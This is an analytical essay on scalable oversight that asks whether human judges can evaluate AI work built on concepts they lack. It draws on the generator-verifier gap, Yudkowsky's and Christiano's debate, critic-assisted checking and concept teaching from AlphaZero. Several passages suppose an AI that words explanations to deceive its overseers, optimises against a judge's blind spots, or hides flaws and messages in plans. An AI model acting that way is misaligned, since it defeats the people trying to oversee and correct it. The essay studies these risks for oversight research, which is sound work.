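# Whether judging superhuman work requires the concepts used to produce it

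## What do producing, judging and having a concept mean here?

The generator–verifier gap is the amount by which checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Checking a finished Sudoku takes a few minutes, for example, though solving it may take an hour. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, rely heavily on this gap because it would let people oversee work they could not have done themselves. Critics answer that the gap disappears when the work depends on concepts the overseer lacks. How far they are right depends a good deal on what we mean by judging work and by having a concept.

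AI developers collect ratings of a system's answers during training and adjust the system so that highly rated answers become more likely. Later they use further ratings to decide what to trust it with. Human experts long set the standard for both. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the examples of fraud detection models, which counted as good if they did as well as professional analysts, and medical models, whose advice had to match that of experienced doctors. This standard stops working once a system surpasses the experts. According to Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI can tackle harder tasks as the technology improves, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not keep pace. Leike expected training on human ratings to start failing at about the point where AI can tackle harder tasks than people can reliably evaluate.

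In 1970, grandmasters could have graded the moves of a chess program such as Mac Hack VI. According to Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, their grades would have ranked chess programs well for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess programs could still be judged by the results of their games, but doctors may not have a comparable measure for medical advice. Manheim imagines a system that correctly recommends a treatment doctors would advise against. Doctors rating that advice would mark it down, so a judge can fail by rejecting good work as well as by passing bad work.

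A poor judge also limits what a developer can get out of a system. Suppose a system writes several answers and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, so that ρ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out a model in which the expected gain in quality is ρ times the gain from a perfect judge. In a simulation with ρ at 0.5 and 4,096 answers to choose from, the judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain, close to what the model predicts. Training makes the problem worse because it pushes answers toward the judge's blind spots, which nothing in this simple case does. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimised a model against a fixed, learned judge, and the judge's score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

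### Producers, judges and checks

In this report, the producer is the person or AI system that makes the work, and the judge is the person, group or weaker AI system that must decide whether the work is good. A specification states exactly what the work must achieve. An outcome check tests what the work does without following how it does it.

A small programming task of Huyen's has all four. A user asks a model for a function that returns the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model is the producer, the user is the judge, and the definition of a greatest common divisor is the specification. For an outcome check, the user runs the function on 15 and 20. If it returns anything other than 5, the user knows it is wrong without reading the code. If it returns 5, it could still be wrong for other pairs of numbers, which the specification also covers, so programmers test more cases. One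 problem in HumanEval, a widely used set of coding tasks, uses seven test cases to check a rule that applies to every possible list of numbers.

The gap between producing and judging varies widely from task to task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei contrasts Sudoku, where a solution is much easier to check than to find, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it. Judging can also be harder than producing. Wei's example is the advice to eat only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. Preparation also changes the gap, since an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark. A claim about the gap for a task should therefore specify what the judge has to work with.

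Any judge is also, in a sense, a slow producer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that someone who can test candidates can produce a good one by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference between a judge and a producer is how much search they need. This holds as stated only if the test is exact. If the judge has only a rough sense of quality, using it to choose among candidates improves the result on average but doesn't guarantee a good one.

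### P and NP

Computer scientists have a precise version of the gap between producing and judging. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, belongs to NP because checking a filled-in grid takes only a pass over its rows, columns and boxes, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every such grid. No one has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

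Leike took this as the classic instance of a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and extended the principle to sport, choosing a smartphone and academic research, while allowing for exceptions in cryptography. NP alone doesn't justify that extension, because it includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. John Wentworth argues in a post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that this supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. As a counterexample, he notes that it is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

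Several readers of the post were unconvinced, and they had a point. The judge can reject any program that does not plainly halt, or require the producer to attach a proof that it does. So the difficulty of judging depends partly on what the judge may demand of the producer, and Wentworth's example shows only that judging can be hard when the judge may demand nothing.

The case for extending the principle is empirical, and Wigderson (2009) makes it at length in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*. He argues that for many of the questions people seriously study, they expect to recognise a solution efficiently when they see it. Fermat's last theorem resisted proof for over three centuries, yet mathematicians checked Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof in a couple of years. Physicists at CERN wrote programs to pick out, from billions of particle collisions a second, the fewer than one in a million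 that carry new information. Shoppers try out a phone before they buy it. Wigderson grants that in science the checking procedure is not fully specified, or even completely conscious. He also remarks that an engineering task comes with testable constraints "or no one would take it on". This is a further reason for caution, because if people mostly take on problems whose solutions they can recognise, their long record of recognising solutions comes from problems selected for that. And the CERN programs keep only the collisions that the physicists had thought to describe beforehand.

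### Three degrees of having a concept

A concept here is an idea that lets its holder sort cases, draw inferences and explain results that others cannot. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what concepts are, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes their importance to categorising and inferring as relatively uncontroversial. One approach described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats a concept of some kind of thing as the body of information a thinker uses to categorise and make inferences.

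People have concepts to different degrees. They may recognise that a concept applies when shown a case, follow an explanation that uses it, or use it to make something new. For example, 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, because the missing squares share a colour, while every domino covers one black square and one white. A student who has met this proof may recognise another as "one of those colouring arguments" without being able to say why it works. A student who follows the proof can go from the missing corners to the conclusion and would notice a false step. It is harder still to use the idea on a new tiling problem, where the board has no colours and the student has to think of a colouring that settles it.

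People can recognise quality well before they can explain or produce it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) notes that people see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to explain what makes it so, let alone write it. Davidson and colleagues found a similar order in language models. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and tested them during training. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it in answer to a question, though with too little exposure they could do neither. Recognition was also less discriminating. After being retrained with a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked for one, but confirmed both the new answer and the old.

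These were facts, and a new cure for a disease doesn't require a new concept of a cure. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests something closer to following an argument. Three models solved hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving. But human annotators supplied the correct marks, so humans could judge the mathematics. Neither experiment tests a judge on ideas that were new to it.

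Someone can have a concept to different degrees, so "judging requires the producer's concepts" could mean several things. It could mean that the judge must be able to use the concepts as the producer did, which would make judging about as demanding as producing. Or it could mean that the judge must be able to follow an explanation, in which case a good teacher might be enough.

### What a judge may have to decide

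Judges also face different questions about the same work: whether it is correct, whether it is worth having, and whether it does harm that nobody asked about.

A specification, where there is one, settles what counts as correct but not what is worth having. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then amends it to require that the solutions be right, that mathematicians be able to understand them, and that the community digest them and build them into its theories. For most of history these goals advanced together, so a correct proof of a hard theorem was a fair sign of progress on the others. Tao expects AI to change this, so that progress on one goal no longer reliably accompanies progress on the rest. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and want to reserve the word "proof"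 for arguments that people can share and learn from. One can reject that definition and still agree that an argument's correctness does not ensure that people can share it or learn from it.

Harm is hard to judge for a different reason. If an assistant points to a line of code and says that a certain input will break it, a programmer can try the input. But the claim that the code contains no such flaw covers every line and every input. One reply to Wentworth's post gives the example of a plan that might conceal a dangerous message. Whoever finds the message can show it to others, but if there is none, that is hard to see from the plan itself. Another reply holds that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching the fraud or the flaw, not certainty. That seems fair for ordinary contracts, where a supplier who often cheats will eventually lose the business, but less so where a single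 miss would be a disaster.

Judges can make the question about harm easier to answer by narrowing what they accept. For example, many websites refuse raw HTML from users because harmless HTML is hard to tell from harmful HTML, and accept text in a restricted format instead. Such a rule also rejects good work that isn't plainly safe, which is likely to include work built on unfamiliar ideas.

### Scale and new ideas

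Much of the AI output that people struggle to judge contains nothing unfamiliar to them. Huyen gives the example of a book summary, which an AI system writes in seconds, though a person may have to read the book to check that the summary is faithful. Tao expects the same problem in mathematics, with proofs piling up faster than volunteer referees can read them. Work of this kind exceeds what people can do only in speed or volume. Its judges are short of time, and the usual remedies apply, such as more readers, spot checks or software that flags doubtful passages. Given enough hours, a competent person could judge all of it using ideas she already has.

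Superhuman work here means work that no human could have produced because it rests on ideas that no human had. Adding more readers does not help to judge such work if they all lack those ideas. They must either learn the ideas or find a way to check the work without them.

It is hard to be sure of an example. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI system that resolved a prominent open problem in mathematics with a surprising construction that the experts had missed. A group of mathematicians that included Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked the proof, simplified it and set it in context. The idea was new to the experts, but they might have found it in time, and they evidently had little trouble following it once they saw it. A proof can also be both very long and new in its ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 runs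 to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which would be too much for any human to read even if every idea in it were familiar. In the statement certifying the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain its new ideas.

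## Why would judging new ideas take the ideas themselves?

The argument that the generator–verifier gap closes for superhuman work has four premises:

1. The work is good because of a concept that the judge lacks.
2. To tell that the work is good, the judge must see why it is good.
3. Seeing why it is good takes the concept.
4. Acquiring the concept costs the judge about as much as discovering it cost the producer, or is beyond the judge altogether.

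If all four are true, judging the work takes about as much effort as producing it, or the judge cannot do it at all.

This argument needs a qualification, because producers must apply concepts as well as discover them. Suppose the producer spends D hours discovering the concept and A hours applying it, while the judge spends L hours learning it and C hours using it to check the work. Producing then takes (D + A) − (L + C) hours more than judging. If L equals D, this gap is A − C, the same as if both people already had the concept. With D at 1,000 hours, A at 50 and C at 10, producing takes 1,050 hours and judging takes 1,010, almost as long. But if most of the producer's effort went into applying the concept, much of the gap would remain even if every premise were true.

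D also depends on the producer, while L depends on the judge. An AI system might discover in an hour a concept that takes a person a year to learn. A human judge could still judge the work if she had a year to learn the concept. For overseeing AI, the most important question is whether the judge can learn the concept in the time she has.

The argument is strongest when a judge has to decide whether something works before using it. Premise 2 may look false because most people know that their refrigerator works without being able to say why, but they know this from using it.

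### The air conditioner

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to bring cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. But they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good solution, because they would not know the facts that make it one.

An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hot. The gas gives off heat outdoors and condenses. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into low-pressure pipes, where it evaporates and becomes much colder than the room, and a fan blows indoor air over the pipes. A related page, *strong uncontainability*, describes observers from the 10th century. Even with an exact blueprint, they would not expect cold air, because they do not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a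 compressor.

The example fits the first three premises well. The machine is good because of a relation the observers have never heard of. They have only a drawing, so they can expect cold air only by working out what the machine would do, which requires knowing that relation.

But Yudkowsky specifies that they see the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". If someone ran the machine for them, they would feel the cold air within minutes and know that it worked without knowing why, so premise 2 would be false. If someone explained it, they would have to learn some physics, but nothing in the example suggests that learning it would take them as much work as discovering it took the physicists. The example therefore shows only that a judge can be helpless when given nothing but a drawing, which doesn't support premise 4.

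Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard, though the novice can safely predict that it will not reach out and upset the board. People can still judge some moves they could not foresee, since a novice who cannot predict a single move can recognise checkmate. Yudkowsky therefore uses a separate term, strong uncontainability, for cases like the air conditioner, in which the agent knows facts that people do not and uses them in strategies that people could not recognise in advance as successful.

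*Strong uncontainability* gives two general reasons to expect such cases. One is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is an example, and the ways people have found to exploit it so far have often seemed very surprising. The other is induction from history, since people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although the people of both were the same species. Both reasons suggest that premise 1 will often be true of work by a more capable mind. However, the historical reason also counts against the idea that the judge could not learn the concept. If people in the 10th century had much the same brains as people in the 20th, they could presumably have learned what they lacked. Strong uncontainability is also impossible in some domains. In tic-tac-toe, played as a formal game with nobody to manipulate, no agent has a strategy that people cannot follow.

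### Plans that people cannot check

The air conditioner example would matter little if judges could always run the machine or get an honest explanation of it. Yudkowsky's later *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons why they might be able to do neither. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone, and several of them concern what people could check. It argues that the AI searches among options that people do not consider, so they cannot foresee all of its options. The AI's outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they cannot tell by inspecting the outputs whether the consequences will be good. And a plan for something that people cannot already do must draw on things the AI has worked out and people have not.

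Yudkowsky applies this to a "pivotal act", a single large act that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He concludes that if an AI output could achieve this, people could not check it before using it.

Unforeseen options make it hard for people to produce what the AI produces, but as with the chess novice, this does not show that they cannot assess an option once they see it. Opaque consequences make an option hard to judge whether or not it involves a new concept. Everyone knows what bison and broccoli are, but nobody can tell by inspection what a diet of them would do to a population.

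The point about plans comes closest to the first three premises, but the plan must also depend on something that the person judging it still cannot assess after seeing it. Someone who is given a completed Sudoku did not know the solution beforehand either, yet she can check it in minutes. MIRI's list illustrates the requirement with the air conditioner again, this time with 13th-century observers who see a correct design and still do not understand why the air comes out cold.

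The list also gives a reason for the condition that nobody runs or explains the machine. If a plan's failure would kill everyone, people cannot test it before deciding whether to try it. Any explanation would come from the AI, which might word it to deceive them. So someone judging such a plan might be like a person who has only a drawing and an explanation of it that she has no reason to believe. This is the best case for premise 2, but it covers only irreversible plans from a producer nobody trusts, not superhuman work in general.

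MIRI's list gives reasons both for and against premise 4. It describes AI thought as so alien that little of it would translate into human thinking, in which case no human judge could grasp the concepts. But Yudkowsky also denies that the difficulties are insoluble in principle. He says that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to the ReLU, a function that neural networks apply to the numbers passing through them. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a more complicated function that worked much less well. Researchers took that long to find the ReLU and establish its value, although a student can learn it in a minute.

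So some ideas take a great deal of work to discover but almost none to learn. But the textbook's readers already trust it. If an AI system had written it, they would have to judge it first.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied later the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim that humans could not verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every area of research and development. He also doubted that AI systems will have so much knowledge that people lack. They might understand things only slightly better than people do, or they might understand less but think much faster. He found it plausible that they will learn much of how to think by predicting humans, and quite possible that they will build most of their scientific knowledge by a process that human scientists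 would recognise.

The record of research and development is good evidence about people judging other people's work, but those judges mostly shared the producers' training or could acquire it, so it is weaker evidence about a judge who lacks the central idea. Christiano's objection to pivotal acts seems stronger. He thinks no single act has to save the world, because AI systems can reduce the danger through many contributions, including ordinary research on alignment. People could try out many of those contributions and learn from the ones that failed, so they would seldom have to judge an idea from a drawing alone.

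### Wentworth and Christiano on checking

Christiano and John Wentworth argued in more detail about checking in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth's example of programs that halt supports the four premises less than it might seem to, because everyone involved knows exactly what halting is. The same is true of an example that one commenter preferred, in which someone multiplies two large primes. The multiplication is easy, but telling from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors seems to require factoring it, which is very hard. The judge here lacks a fact, which the producer could supply by writing down the two primes. Judging can therefore be hard even when the judge lacks no concept, and premise 1 is false of both examples.

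Another commenter noticed that the meaning of "generate" had changed. When people say that solving is harder than checking, they mean finding a solution to a given problem. Writing a program that halts is more like choosing a problem to fit an existing solution. The producer cannot do this when the judge sets the problem.

Christiano thought the example depended on borderline cases. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. The judge can send the pile back and ask for a taller one, because she has the concept of height and so knows what would make the case clearer. Yudkowsky's 11th-century observers could also send back the sketch, but they could usefully ask only for a demonstration or an explanation.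 A demonstration would let them judge the machine without seeing why it works, while an explanation would help only if they could learn from it. If they got neither, they would reject a working air conditioner.

Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes from adversaries, who look for work that will fool the judge, and from claims that must hold for every possible input. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers need not catch every problem. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if authors faced the same penalty for including an error. His reply is fair as a point about the gap in difficulty, since a higher standard makes both jobs harder.

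Christiano's more constructive suggestion was to have AI systems help with the checking by pointing out flaws. An attacker can put all his effort into hiding one flaw while the defender has to look everywhere, but once a critic has found the flaw, the judge only has to confirm it. This would replace premise 2 with the weaker requirement that the judge can tell whether each objection to the work is sound, even without seeing why the work is good. Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is really hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He noted that a critic can prove a flaw in software by attacking the program, even if the judge cannot follow the critic's reasoning.

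One commenter objected that this procedure has no clear end. The critic finds a flaw, the producer fixes it, and the critic finds another. When the critic has nothing left to report, the judge can conclude the work is sound only if she can trust the critic to have found every flaw. If the work uses a new concept, there is a second problem, because some flaws may be impossible to state without that concept. Unless someone can demonstrate such a flaw with an attack or a failed test, the judge can't evaluate the objection any better than she could evaluate the work.

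Wentworth doubted that anyone would notice the examples Christiano was asking for. If a flaw is hard to confirm, people will mostly fail to confirm it, so the absence of known cases is very weak evidence that they are rare. Many independent searches can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a search would miss such cases 95% of the time if they were common, and would always find nothing if they were not. One empty search then lowers the odds that they are common by only 5%, but fifty independent ones lower the odds by more than 90%. However, fifty people who all lack the same concept would all miss the same flaw, so their searches are not independent and together provide little more evidence than one.

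In reply, Christiano proposed looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to notice, or that require a lot of expertise to evaluate. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is evidence about hidden flaws, but the contestants build their tricks from features of a programming language that experts already understand, so the contest does not test flaws that depend on unfamiliar ideas. Wentworth cited the notorious unreliability of juries, which suggested to him that people often cannot confirm an error even after a lawyer has explained it. His evidence is no stronger, because the courts may have explained the criteria badly or the jurors may have ignored them,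 as another reader pointed out.

One comment described a mathematical limit on how hard checking can be. Suppose the producer is working on a fixed yes-or-no problem, such as whether a given Sudoku grid has a solution, and has a method that always either finds a proof that the answer is yes or correctly reports that no proof exists. The judge can then ignore the producer's proof, run the method herself and accept if it finds one. So if the judge may choose what counts as a proof, checking a fixed problem takes no more work than solving it by such a method. The halting problem is not a counterexample, because no such method exists for it.

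This rules out a negative gap, but there may still be no gap, since a judge who repeats the producer's work saves no effort. She also needs a reason to think the method is correct, which she may not be able to see without the new concept. But according to the same comment, if P and NP differ, some problems have a proof system in which checking a proof is fast but finding one is slow. With such a system, the judge follows fixed steps that do not depend on how the producer found the proof, so premise 2 is false for those problems.

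### Which premise each reply denies

Christiano doubts that AI knowledge will be very alien, which counts against premise 1. The premise still holds for superhuman work by definition. But if Christiano is right, such work may be rarer than Yudkowsky expects, and judges with enough time and help may be able to evaluate most of what AI systems produce.

Most other replies to the argument deny premise 2. A judge may run the machine, have a program check a formal proof, question an untrusted prover or compare a prediction with what happened. Each method can give her grounds for accepting the work without seeing why it is good. These methods need more than a drawing, such as a machine that is safe to run or a claim exact enough to prove.

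The reply that the judge can be taught the idea denies premise 4, and whether it succeeds depends on how fully premise 3 requires her to have the concept. Christiano observes that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise important new ideas without being able to generate them. If the judge can see why the work is good just by following an explanation, premise 4 is true only if learning to follow one takes as much work as discovering the idea, and the ReLU is a counterexample. If she needs the producer's full command of the concept, premise 4 becomes more plausible but premise 3 does not, because students see why the domino proof works long before they can invent a proof like it. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same sense of having the concept. There does not seem to be such a sense for the kinds of ideas people have had so far, though there might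 be for ideas that no human could follow at all.

Even if all these replies succeed, the judge still has to decide what to test for, and that may also require the new concept. In the 1930s manufacturers began filling refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons instead of poisonous or flammable gases. The machines worked, and the new compounds were much safer than the old ones by the tests engineers thought to apply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from these compounds could destroy the ozone layer. Running the machines longer would not have revealed this to engineers in the 1930s, because they did not know to look for such an effect.

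## Is a new concept much cheaper to learn than to discover?

Archimedes worked out the area between a parabola and a straight line in the third century BC. Newton and Leibniz found a general method for such problems in the seventeenth century, and mathematicians settled on a rigorous definition of a limit only in the nineteenth. A student now learns calculus in a term or two. If new concepts are generally like this, premise 4 is false, because learning one takes the judge far less effort (L) than discovering it took the producer (D).

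However, calculus makes learning look easier, compared with discovery, than it would be for the first judge of a new idea. Few people worked on areas and slopes for most of those two thousand years, so the search took less effort than the dates suggest. Teachers have since had three centuries to improve their explanations. The curriculum also leaves out ideas that nobody managed to teach, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

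### Finding an idea and stating it

Much of the difference between L and D comes from search. Suppose a producer must find one good idea among 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) equally plausible candidates by trying them one at a time. The search takes up to 1.1 trillion trials, and about half that on average. The producer can then identify the idea to anyone who has the same list by sending its number, which takes 40 bits, about as much as five letters of text. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the search but adds only one bit to the message.

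The search takes this long because a failed trial gives no hint about where to look next. A safe with 40 switches has 2^40 settings, but if it clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, a thief can set the switches one by one. Researchers usually get some hints of this kind. For example, Archimedes had the right answer for one curve long before anyone had a general method. So learning has the largest advantage over discovering for ideas that look no better than their rivals until someone has worked them out completely.

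The message is short for a different reason, which is that the producer and the judge have the same list of candidates.

### Teaching by example

Computer scientists have a measure of how many examples it takes to teach an idea to someone who has such a list. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, treat an idea as a rule that answers yes or no for every case. The learner knows all the rules that might be the right one. The teacher chooses some cases and gives the right answer for each, and has taught the rule when no other rule on the list fits them all. The teaching dimension of a list is the number of examples the teacher needs for whichever rule needs the most. In symbols, for a list C,

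TD(C) = max over c in C of (min |T|),

where T ranges over the sets of correctly answered cases that only c fits. Goldman and Kearns don't let the teacher and learner agree on a code, such as using the choice of the first case to stand for the rule's number. The examples must work for any learner who sticks to rules that fit them.

Suppose some of 1,000 points in a row have a hidden mark. A discoverer can ask about one point at a time, while a teacher knows which points are marked and can choose which ones to show.

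| What the learner already knows | Most questions needed to find the rule | Examples needed to teach it |
|---|---|---|
| The marks start somewhere and continue to the end | about 10 | 2 |
| Exactly one point has a mark | 999 | 1 |
| At most one point has a mark | 1,000 | 1 if there is a mark, 1,000 if there is none |

If the marks start somewhere and continue to the end, the discoverer can find the start by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining points, which rules out half the possibilities each time. The teacher needs to show only two points, the last one without a mark and the first one with a mark. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares these methods with learning from random examples, where the expected error shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of examples.

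A single marked point is much harder to find, because each "no" rules out only one point, but the teacher can just show it. This advantage disappears if no point is marked and the learner doesn't already know that. The teacher then has to show all 1,000 points, since after 999 the last could still be marked. A programmer who wants to convince someone that code contains no flaw has the same problem.

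Goldman and Kearns also prove that teaching a rule never takes more examples than the learner would need questions to find it, because the teacher can give the answers those questions would have produced. So in this model L is never greater than D, and is often much smaller.

But in this model the learner already knows the candidate rules, and a new concept may be missing from her list. Two examples are enough to teach her where the marks begin only because she knows that they continue to the end. If any set of points might be marked, there are 2^1000 possibilities, and two examples leave 2^998 of them. The teacher would have to show her every point. Someone who lacks the idea of a threshold is in this position. The teaching dimension is the number of examples a learner needs to pick a rule from her list, and it doesn't measure how hard it is to improve the list.

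A definition can sometimes do that. A child who understands division can learn what a prime number is from one sentence. L then depends on how long the definition is in terms the judge already knows, and an idea that takes the producer 40 bits to state might take a book to explain to the judge. Teaching the idea through examples instead is not always practical. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that the number of examples needed to teach some logical formulas grows exponentially, even though the formulas are short enough to write down.

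### What makes learning expensive

The terms in a definition may need definitions of their own. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2008) looks for the effect of such prerequisites on inventors, arguing that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers must either study longer or learn a narrower field and work in teams. The average number of inventors on a US patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. Jones estimates from the birth dates of about 56,000 inventors that the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, but controlling for the differences had little effect.

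An increase of 0.66 years per decade is modest. It suggests that people kept up with a great deal of new technology by studying for a few more years and dividing their labour more. Jones's example of this division is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had the architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin. A group of judges can also divide the labour, though someone still has to check whether the parts fit together.

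AI could make the burden heavier in two ways. It could add to the stock of knowledge much faster than human inventors did. And because a developer can copy a trained system, AI has to learn the prerequisites only once, while each new human judge has to learn them from the beginning.

Some of the effort of learning a concept comes from poor explanation rather than from the idea itself. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research debt*, compare reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain, and complain that researchers treat the climb as a rite of passage. They think it could be massively easier if more people wrote outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks. On this view, L is often high because nobody has yet explained the idea well. Better explanations could lower it in the long run, but judges of new work have to start before a textbook exists. Their best hope is that the producer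 writes one, and an AI system that can find the idea may well be able to explain it better than most human authors would.

Even a clear statement can have consequences that take a long time to work out. In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. Bennett's example is a table of the daily positions of the moon and planets for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, which fit on a page, but it saves its owner the calculation. The rules of chess are also short, and they determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody has worked out the answer.

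A judge may therefore receive a complete statement of an idea in a minute but need years to see why it is good. The producer can help by also sending the results of the calculation, but then the judge has to check or trust them.

### The abc dispute

Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture is probably the best-known case in which experts tried to learn new concepts to judge a proof and did not agree on the outcome. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It is that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many such triples have a c that exceeds the product raised to that power. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so c is unusually large compared with the product, 30.

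Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers in August 2012 in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The papers total about 500 pages and rely on a framework he developed, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, and on much of his earlier work. In 2015 Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist who supports the proof, estimated that even an expert in a neighbouring field would need some 500 hours to understand it. Mochizuki estimated that a graduate student would need about ten years.

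Five hundred hours is much less than Mochizuki must have spent developing the theory, so even here, by a supporter's figures, L is well below D for an expert. But the judge has to spend those hours before she knows whether the proof is sound. If one in twenty such claims were sound, she would spend 10,000 hours on average for each sound result. So learning a concept can take less time than discovering it and still take more time than most judges are willing to spend.

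In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki and left convinced that there was no proof. Their objection concerns Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, on which the result depends. The argument compares several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that matching up the copies consistently makes the resulting inequality too weak to be useful. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory because they had removed essential distinctions between the copies when simplifying it. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists outside his circle remained unconvinced.

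They evidently still regarded the conjecture as open in December 2026. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) describes the excitement when Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working heavily with Anthropic's AI system Claude, had proved it and solved many other famous problems in number theory. According to Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026), the initial release consisted of 41 files that state the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with placeholders for the proofs. Complete proofs would settle the conjecture but not the dispute, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

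It is hard to say how far the dispute supports premise 4. The critics may lack a concept that Mochizuki's supporters have acquired, in which case some of the best-qualified people in the world failed to learn it from its inventor. Or the step may be wrong, and there is nothing to learn that would make it right. In either case, I am inclined to expect that a reader would study the step, not see why it holds, and be unable to tell whether the fault is hers.

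### Learning from programs that play better than people

Board games offer cleaner evidence, since everyone agrees that the best programs are stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

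The researchers first had to find the concepts. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a second list, v, that made the dot product v·z at least as high at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected ones. Where the concept was something to avoid, v·z had to be at least as low instead. They also made v as sparse as they could, to limit irrelevant information.

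In the next stage, AlphaZero taught the candidate concepts to an earlier version of itself. For each concept, the researchers chose a student that agreed with AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Some of these were probably familiar ideas, or ideas that applied to only one position, so it doesn't follow that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that a machine had already learned. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

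The student network allows a rare direct comparison of learning with discovering. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played these positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. A pass and a round are different units, but the difference is very large.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

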